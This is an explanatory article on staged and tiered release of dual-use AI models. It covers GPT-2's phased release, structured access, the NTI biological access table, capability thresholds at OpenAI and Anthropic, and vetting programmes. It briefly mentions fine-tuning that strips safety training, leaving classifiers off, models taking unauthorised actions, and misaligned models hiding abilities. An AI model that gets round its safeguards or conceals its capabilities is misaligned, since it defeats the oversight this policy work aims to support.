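# Staged and tiered release of dual-use AI models

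## What staged and tiered release mean

A dual-use artificial intelligence (AI) model has abilities that can be used for both protective and harmful work. Developers limit access to these models in two main ways. In a staged release, the developer widens access over time, from few users to many or from limited to full functions. In a tiered release, the developer gives different groups of users different levels of access at the same time. Developers now apply these limits mainly to models with strong abilities in computer security and biology.

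In computer security, the same request can serve a good or a bad purpose. A model that finds a flaw in a program helps both the maintainer who wants to repair it and the intruder who wants to exploit it. Biology offers less obvious cases. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of two AI models, describes a test on adeno-associated viruses, which are used to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help a drug company build a better carrier for a therapy or help somebody else design a dangerous virus.

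*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes AI as dual use on two levels: people can use a system directly for good or bad ends, and they can modify a system that its makers designed only for good ones. How easily they can modify it depends on what the developer releases.

### Weights, safeguards and control

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it turns a request into an answer. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model and alter it. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training.

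Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others run alongside the model, such as a classifier, which is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Once the weights are released, fine-tuning can undo the trained refusals, and anyone who runs the model on a private machine can leave the classifier off. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that users can weaken a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

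With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The provider can monitor what users ask, cap the number of requests, change the safeguards and close accounts. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up nearly all of this control, and nobody can recall the copies. A licence may forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes against the explicit terms of their licence. They also distinguish "open-weight" from "open source", because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code that outsiders would need to rebuild the model.

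### Access over time and access between users

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, picture tiered access as a grid. The rows are groups of users: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. The columns are ways of using the model: a chat window, an API for queries, an API that permits fine-tuning, and a download of the weights. Each cell needs its own decision. Staged release adds dates to the grid, so a group denied one kind of access in April may get it in June.

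Anthropic's Mythos-class models followed roughly this course in 2026. In April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations (Schneier on Security, *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, 2026), including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, under Project Glasswing. In June it released one new model under two names. Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned a programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the cybersecurity ones, for selected biologists. The widening from April to June was staged release, and the difference between Fable and Mythos was tiered access. A US government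 directive led Anthropic to take both models offline within days. Two weeks later, officials let Mythos 5 return to a small group, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

### GPT-2, the first staged release

The practice of staged release came from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software maker before the public. The US developer OpenAI brought the term "staged release" into AI in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that produced coherent paragraphs after learning to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the harms the company feared: misleading news articles, online impersonation, automated abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-produced spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away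 passwords or money).

In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. (OpenAI's first posts give slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.) From May the company also shared the larger versions with partners in AI and security research, so the release was tiered as well as staged.

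The delay annoyed many researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, recount that two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious actor could do the same. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they posed dangers but argued that this was a reason for more openness.

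By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But its partners had shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small difference between the two largest models made OpenAI more willing to publish the full one. A detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought that rate was too low to rely on the detector alone.

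It is hard to credit the delay in releasing GPT-2 with the lack of visible misuse. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, and the result would have been the same if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

### Structured access and the range of release options

Holding back the larger sizes was also a crude way to prevent harm. Shevlane observes that the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and that anyone could modify them. Shevlane classes the case as selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes some information and withholds the rest. No amount of practical know-how is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model didn't work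 without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it.

Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use a model without possessing it. It needs controls on use and controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer who does not want a model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet users and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from escaping these rules by retraining the model or building their own copy. Hosting the model prevents most of this because users never hold the weights, but they can still train a new model on its answers unless the provider limits queries. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was an early example of structured access. Approved customers reached it through an API,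 and OpenAI allowed some proposed uses, banned others and judged the rest case by case.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for releasing a model on a spectrum of six levels, drawing on models that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and chosen samples | Everything | Google's Imagen |
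| Gradual or staged | Access that grows over a set period | Later stages, but not weights already published | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through an app or website | Who uses the model and how; outsiders can do little research | Midjourney |
| API | Queries from other software, sometimes fine-tuning | The same, with more room for outside research | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Very little; users can disable filters | Meta's OPT-175B |
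| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Almost nothing | BLOOM |

As release becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study a model more thoroughly, but the developer finds it harder to contain the risks. Staged release fits awkwardly among the six levels because it describes movement between the other five. Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating is weakest for downloads, because an approved user can pass the file on. Leaks can also undermine staged release. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to host the model before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

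OpenAI finished its staged release of GPT-2 by publishing the full model's weights. By 2026 leading developers worked differently. Anthropic, for example, widened access to its Mythos-class models but kept them hosted, so it could still change the safeguards or revoke a user's access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, an October 2026 proposal, calls for the most capable systems to be available only through hosted interfaces or access agreements with identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access. Fears about release also had more evidence behind them than in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasts the GPT-2 episode with the thousands of vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found in operating systems and browsers.

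### When restriction improves security

A restriction keeps a model from defenders as well as attackers. It improves security only if it hinders attackers more than defenders and attackers cannot get something equally good elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe developed this reasoning for AI research in general, including the publication of trained models.

Shevlane and Dafoe use "counterfactual possession" to describe whether an attacker would get the knowledge without publication, through independent discovery or from other attackers. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have produced it. A state with its own AI researchers may gain little from a release that helps many weaker groups a great deal, so it is a mistake to consider only the most capable attacker. They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same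 thing, and argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

That is a sound way to choose a norm for a field, but a company setting a release date also has to consider its rivals. In May 2019, OpenAI cited the likelihood of replication as one reason for publishing the next size of GPT-2. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Such a gap roughly limits how long a restriction can matter. The same doubt arose over Mythos. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic wanted to give defenders more time, but the article's headline suggested that the real risks may already be out there.

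Whether defenders or attackers gain more from a release depends largely on whether a cheap fix exists and how fast it spreads. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and distribute the fix online, so publishing the flaw after warning the maker tends to help defenders. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine, and knowledge of how to make them does little to help defenders.

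Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice by phone, and no software patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice. The argument dates from 2020, when the main worry was text and voice generators rather than models that find software flaws. Those flaws are comparatively easy to repair, so a head start for defenders can do lasting good. In biology, a head start is worth less where no countermeasure is in sight, so the case for lasting limits is stronger.

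Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security. It leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, which they accept could outweigh a loss of security.

### Power, science and the cost of restriction

The main objection to restriction is that it concentrates power and slows defence and science. Only a few companies have the data and computers to build the strongest models, and Solaiman points out that gating leaves the critical decisions with those same companies. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) adds that most closed models come from the United States or China, which leaves Europe and the Global South with little say. The companies' choices are also hard to check. Kembery and Reed describe access decisions as often ad hoc and opaque, and note that a developer may prefer the arrangement that attracts the most paying customers. Kelly reported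 in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (September 2026) that Anthropic had for the first time left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release evaluations of its models.

Restricted access also holds back defence and science. Most organisations outside Project Glasswing got no Mythos-class model until June 2026, and the one they then received would not help with many security tasks. Biologists who asked Fable 5 questions mostly got answers from the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that its classifiers sometimes flagged harmless requests. Kembery and Reed add that tight access can delay AI safety research and so increase later risks.

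Shevlane takes the worry about power seriously but doubts that open release would solve it. Open release lets each user do as they like with a model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Wide availability may even favour people who already have power. An employee, for example, cannot ask to run a workplace surveillance system on the boss. Shevlane proposes placing developers' access decisions under governments or independent bodies.

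This is a reply to the claim that openness amounts to democracy, but a weaker one to critics of how companies restrict access in practice, because a developer that picks its own users without outside control holds the power those critics dispute. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a partial remedy, a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access instead of the developer. Testers could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing their access.

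## How risk levels are matched to kinds of access

A tiered scheme needs a rule that sets conditions for a model's users according to how dangerous the model is judged to be. The danger depends on what the model can do and how much of it a user receives. One of the most explicit rules comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers.

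### The NTI access table

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out the NTI's rules for tools that learn from biological data and produce biological predictions or designs. Carter and Butchello began with six interviews with developers and funders who had restricted access to such tools or considered it. They then interviewed 15 people about an early version and discussed a full draft at a workshop in September 2025. The framework is based on expert opinion, and they report no trial of whether it reduces misuse.

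The scheme has four risk levels and two forms of access. Users either receive the full model (code, training data and weights) or query a hosted copy through an API.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API, with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
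| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

"Legitimate" mostly means affiliated with an institution or group that has a proper interest in such tools, and the checks get stricter as the risk level rises. From level 2 upward, the condition for using the API is the same as the condition for receiving the full model one risk level lower, while level 1 has no restriction to relax.

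API users face the lighter condition for getting access because the host can supervise their use afterward, whereas a developer who has handed over the full model cannot. The host can monitor the number and pattern of queries, ask heavy users for more proof of identity, and refuse requests for designs related to a high-risk pathogen.

Carter and Butchello also argue that the lighter condition is fairer. Tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An API supplies the computing power and requires less technical skill, so a small laboratory may get more from it than from weights it cannot run.

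The discount of exactly one level is a judgement, and whether it is justified depends on how well the supervision works. Carter and Butchello concede that many of the monitoring methods are underdeveloped. Supervision is weakest at level 2, where anyone may use the API without an identity check. The host may notice a suspicious series of queries and block the account, but may not know who was behind it.

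The table also simplifies what developers can release. Code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new method. With both the code and the training data, a skilled person with enough computing power can build an equivalent model, so withholding the weights gives little protection unless training is very expensive. For full models, Carter and Butchello add licence terms on sharing. Recipients of a level 2 tool may pass it only to other identifiable, legitimate users, and recipients of a level 3 or 4 tool may not pass it on.

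### Two models in the table

To find a tool's risk level, a developer first asks how far someone could misuse it. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool. In one scenario, someone uses a protein-engineering model to design more harmful toxins. They adapted the list from a 2025 risk index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe.

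Three further factors can raise the level. The first is new experimental data, because information about pathogens is scarce and a model trained on new laboratory results may have abilities that no other model has. The second is the ability to produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, especially if experiments have confirmed that they work. The third is generality, meaning useful results across a wide range of organisms. The framework does not assign points or weights to these factors, so two careful assessors could reach different levels.

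One of its examples is a model trained on the genomes of an adeno-associated virus, the carrier used in gene therapy, to design variants that escape existing immunity. Such variants would help patients whose immune systems would otherwise attack the therapy, but someone designing a dangerous virus would also want it to escape immunity. The model probably would not work for other viruses, and Carter and Butchello put it at level 3. At that level, a university group must be identifiable and legitimate to use the model through an API, and must also give a reason if it wants to download the model, while anonymous users cannot get access in either form.

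Another example is a general model trained on a large, varied set of protein or genome sequences. It works across many domains of life, but nobody has validated it in experiments. Carter and Butchello put it at level 2, so an anonymous hobbyist could query it through an API but not download it.

Although generality is supposed to raise risk, the broader model seems to get the lower rating because its designs have not been tested in experiments, so a would-be attacker cannot rely on them. That level 2 rating could stop being a useful guide to risk if someone downloaded the model, trained it further on dangerous pathogens and tested the results in a laboratory. The new model would resemble the framework's example for level 4, which learned from high-risk pathogen genomes and was validated with new experimental data.

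Some companies already use similar rules. Google DeepMind lets anyone query a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, but offers the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. This arrangement resembles the level 2 row, although the non-commercial condition suggests that business interests as well as biosecurity shaped the rule.

### Schemes for general-purpose models

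A general-purpose model is harder to place because it may be harmless in one field and dangerous in another. In 2024, Kembery and Reed proposed the Access Assessment Matrix, their grid of user groups and kinds of access, for such models. Each cell contains a verdict on the evidence rather than conditions like those in the NTI table. The verdict is that there is strong evidence the access would be safe and highly beneficial, that more research is needed, or that there are signs the risks might outweigh the benefits.

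To fill in the matrix, a developer would test the model separately under each kind of access, because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a chat window does not. The developer would also estimate each group's skill, time and resources, and commit in advance to when it would widen or withdraw access. Where the evidence was unclear, Kembery and Reed suggested a long trial through a closely monitored API. They filled their published example with hypothetical values, and the matrix is more useful for recording decisions than for making them. One advantage over the NTI table, which gives an answer for every rated tool however uncertain the rating, is that a developer can use the matrix to record that the answer is not yet known.

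*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* offers a firmer rule. Its first tier, AI for Learning, allows open weights and anonymous use of deliberately limited systems. The second, AI for Exploration, serves research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. The third, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is for vetted organisations. Assessors rate each system on four axes, each of which points to a tier, and the highest of the four wins:

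T = max{T_C(C), T_A(A), T_D(D), T_S(S)}

Here C is capability and A is autonomy, which is scored from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources or start other agents. D stands for the consequences of failure or misuse in the system's field, and S combines the system's declared purpose with the evidence that it is safe. Because the rule takes the maximum, a good score on one axis cannot offset a bad one on another. For example, a modest tutoring system might belong in the first tier based on its purpose, but if it can also work for long periods with authority to act on outside accounts, its autonomy would push it towards the third.

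The proposal also puts a ceiling on access. If X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone, then X may not exceed B(C, A, D, S). The ceiling B never rises as capability (C), autonomy (A) or consequences (D) increase, and never falls as the evidence of safety (S) improves. The proposal gives no values for B and no numerical boundary between the second and third tiers. It recommends setting that boundary mainly by tests for dangerous abilities, and using training compute only to set a minimum tier, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

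Taking the highest rating is cautious, but a mistake on any one axis can then shut out harmless users. The proposal also treats biological design coarsely, as a single high-consequence field, whereas Carter and Butchello put the virus model at level 3 and a predictor of protein interactions at level 1. A regulator could use the broad tiers to sort general-purpose systems and still need something like the NTI table for specialised biological ones.

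### Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading developers work with capability thresholds. A threshold describes an ability, and a model that reaches it triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this method to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI defines "High" capability as something that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as something that could open unprecedented new ones. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria:

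- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. In expert-led tests it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer when the browser opened a file. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards against both attackers using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. The 2025 framework had not specified how to respond to Critical capability, as the outside analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*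 pointed out, so OpenAI apparently settled many of the details while Astra was already in development. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Despite Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release on 3 September, with stricter refusals for users whom the company had flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI limited only the most advanced cybersecurity functions, which went first to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The testers included the US government and people responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. The company also accepted that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work, according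 to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Anthropic's thresholds lead to access rules more directly in biology than in cybersecurity. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic promises classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users, which amounts to two tiers of access. The second threshold covers new kinds of weapons and requires protections that are at least as strong and apply to more uses. The other two deal with sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Cybersecurity has no threshold of its own, although Anthropic's tightest limits on its Mythos-class models were in that field.

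Anthropic's thresholds also bind the company less than they once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy tied each capability level to required protections, and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put them in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow by itself. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of AI development. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

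A capability threshold requires a developer to add protections but, unlike the NTI table, mostly leaves open which users may have which kind of access. Kembery and Reed complained in 2024 that OpenAI's framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define the term. Astra's testers are unnamed, which suggests that outsiders still have little means of checking developers' choices about access.

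### Where classification breaks

Each of these rules depends on a sound risk rating, but there is no settled way to rate many biological tools. Carter and Butchello found that organisations often judged biosecurity risks ad hoc and with little guidance. Even well-resourced developers used assessments specific to their own tools. A proper assessment requires knowing how people develop biological weapons, where they get stuck and what else they could use, and many academic developers have no access to such expertise. Similar tools may therefore face different rules, and a person whom one developer turns away may get the same help from another.

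More money and staff do not solve the problem. Anthropic admits that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This leaves room for judgement just when a company most wants to release its product.

Developers also rate their own models. The MAIAM proposal calls this fast but notes that it lacks independent verification. Thresholds set by law carry more authority but are slow and coarse, so the proposal prefers an independent body to certify the tiers. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. A trust that helps govern the company can also ask for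 a review.

A company may give its model a high risk rating even when it has a commercial interest in a lenient one. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, yet the company gave Astra its highest rating and delayed the release. A high rating can also advertise how powerful a model is. The stronger objection to self-rating is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company judged its model carefully or chose the rating that suited it.

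Even an honest risk rating may not make clear what is being rated. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two statements that Anthropic made a day apart in November. In an amended prospectus, it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, based on what it expected from future models. In the safety report for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's overall progress and the second a single model. A rule that based access on this threshold would have to specify which of these it meant.

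Ratings can also go out of date within weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said only that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. By 1 September, further tests had convinced OpenAI that the model met the threshold. OpenAI could still delay the model's release. But people keep discovering abilities after a release, as they learn to write better prompts and build better software around a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limits on its assessment of misaligned models: they might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

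Discovering late that a model's risk was rated too low does far less damage if the model is hosted. If a developer learns that a level 2 tool belongs at level 3, it can start asking API users for identification the next day, but it cannot require anything of people who have already downloaded the weights. Users can also modify downloaded models. The MAIAM proposal cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and argues that a rating of the original model does not carry over to altered copies. These are good reasons to host a model first when its rating is uncertain and decide about downloads later, much as Kembery and Reed suggested with their monitored trial.

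A model's risk also depends on the tools connected to it. OpenAI qualified Astra's Critical rating by saying the model has these abilities "with the right tools and access". The published cybersecurity results came from the version with Daybreak Blue access, so they do not describe what an ordinary customer gets. The autonomy axis in the MAIAM proposal captures part of this, but only if assessors rate the whole system and repeat the rating when somebody gives it new powers. Carter and Butchello assume in their user checks that a tool's results stay on a computer, and warn that a link to laboratory robots may call for more oversight. A customer who makes that link through an API could raise the risk without changing the model.

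## How users are vetted

In a vetted-user programme, a developer checks applicants and gives those it approves more access than the public has. The developer must establish who the applicant is, whether their organisation is legitimate, and whether their work needs this access. It must also check that the account is secure, because anyone who steals or borrows an approved login bypasses the other checks.

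### Checks borrowed from DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order already screen both orders and customers, because a customer could request a genetic sequence from a dangerous virus or a toxin. Carter and Butchello report that when a sequence does not resemble a pathogen or toxin, the best practice is to check that the customer has an institutional affiliation. If it does resemble one, companies often ask for documents proving that the institution is legitimate and for approval signed by its biosafety officer.

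Carter and Butchello modelled the user checks in the NTI framework on this practice. The checks add up as a tool's risk level rises:

| Risk level of the tool | Checks added for people who want the full model |
|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | None |
| 2 (low) | An automated check of an email address or phone number, and a check that the user belongs to an institution or group with a proper interest in such tools |
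| 3 (medium) | Firmer proof of identity, such as a video call or government identification; signs that the user is part of the scientific community, such as publications; a training course on preventing misuse, if one exists |
| 4 (high) | Proof of a specific project, such as grant papers, evidence of institutional oversight, or confirmation from a colleague who knows the plans |

People who use a hosted copy go through the checks for one level lower. At level 2, the vetter can accept an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of the user's affiliation. If the vetter doesn't recognize the institution, they can look for its website.

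Even the level 4 checks are lighter than those DNA synthesis companies apply to worrying orders. AI tools produce only information, while these companies ship physical material. But a synthesis company can judge each customer against a particular sequence, whereas an AI developer has to approve a download or an account before it sees any request. The developer therefore relies heavily on what applicants say about their plans.

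### Who may apply

Anthropic runs one of the most detailed vetting schemes for cybersecurity. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that the company had two programmes for six months, Project Glasswing for its Mythos models and the original Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on other Claude models. Anthropic merged them on 6 October 2026, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

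The new programme has three tiers, which permit progressively riskier work. The middle tier is named after red teams, groups that attack an organisation's systems with permission in order to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, gives these entry rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Firms and in-house teams whose main work is authorised attack | Teams authorised to attack critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
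| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | None |

In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

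OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a similar division. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers authorised attack, although OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception. An organisation gives a vetter more to check, such as a business registration and a record of past work, and has managers who can supervise the user.

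OpenAI's access routes for biology are for institutions and research teams. GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life sciences research, has a Discovery tier for everyday scientific work and a Research tier for the most advanced work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations can apply if they have a business agreement with the company, and laboratories at US universities can use a separate academic plan. Applicants approved for Discovery need another review to use Research. Organisations that only want to use OpenAI's general models for biology can apply for a different tier, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

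Rosalind Biodefense is a more selective scheme in which OpenAI pays for the use of GPT-Rosalind in projects that defend against biological threats. OpenAI invites applications from academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams and from small to midsized companies. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says qualified applicants anywhere in the world may apply. A separate track serves selected US government and allied partners.

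### Checking the applicant's identity

An individual applying to Anthropic needs an original government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number, and only an owner or administrator of its account can apply. Approval covers only the account used to apply, so a researcher approved on a personal account cannot use that access on an employer's account.

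van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, described applying to the earlier, single-level version. van de Meer, a German security blogger, was using Claude for programming when a classifier stopped an answer and passed the conversation to a weaker model. The application began with an identity check, followed by questions about the intended work and a request for evidence that Anthropic could verify publicly. The blogger supplied the blog itself and some public profiles, and Anthropic's safeguards team reviewed the application.

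For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI also checks that the applicant has authority to represent the institution. Any authorised, verified member may apply, but a verified owner or administrator must then accept the terms and authorise activation. This makes it harder for an employee to get access without the institution's knowledge. Someone with a university email address is not automatically covered by another laboratory's approval.

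An identity check can stop people who use invented names, and it may deter those who fear being traced. But it reveals little about intent, since a malicious applicant may have a genuine passport and a real job.

### Evidence about the organisation

For the Defense tier, Anthropic only asks a company to go through business verification, describe its security work and accept the terms. Red Team Access requires more paperwork, and the amount depends on the kind of organisation.

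A company with its own red team must prove that it has a serious security programme. It can do so with the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, a recognised security certificate or audit report, or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least 12 months. It must name the team and its leader, give the approximate headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of the team's ability, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Government red teams must meet much the same requirements but do not have to prove that they have a security programme.

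A firm that tests other companies' systems can qualify with a single item in its own name. One option is a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws. Others are the right to assign CVE numbers, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a testing accreditation. A smaller firm with none of these must meet all of the following conditions:

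- Its business registration is at least a year old.
- It has public information about its testing services.
- At least two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security.
- It can show a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, on public registers and other sites. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval.

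These items provide different kinds of evidence about an applicant. A CVE credit is some evidence of good conduct, because the flaw the applicant found was added to the public catalogue. A professional certificate mainly proves skill, which a dangerous applicant may also have. A client reference suggests that real businesses trust the firm, but it is little evidence about each of its employees. Anthropic therefore also requires organisations in the upper two tiers to confirm that they carry out background checks.

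### Whether the work needs the access

A legitimate organisation may not need the access it requests. Anthropic tells developers who review their own code or repair known flaws that they can use its public models. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems, and must list the work they cannot do with Red Team Access. A company does not qualify just because it runs a power grid, since most of its security work is defensive. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

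Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, which gives the highest level of access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). New applicants must demonstrate a need for it.

Anthropic's initial approval covers only security work on the applicant's own systems and independent searches for flaws under the rules of a bug bounty or disclosure program. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a further approval for each service. It must explain how the service works and who operates the model, and a company officer must sign off. Clients may receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but they may not prompt the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers do either. Without these rules, one approved firm could give model access to many people Anthropic had never checked.

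OpenAI likewise limits Daybreak to internal use and directs companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. A commercial contract does not guarantee access. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, risk and intended use, and how far they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion favours people whose work protects many others, such as maintainers of widely used software, but it also means OpenAI could turn down an honest applicant because their work seems less valuable.

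The biology programmes put more weight on the purpose of the work. In *Request access*, a form from GPT-Rosalind's preview period, OpenAI asked for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, strong governance and tightly controlled access. For its general models, it requires a biology research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A cancer institute seeking help with cancer drugs, for example, would easily meet this requirement.

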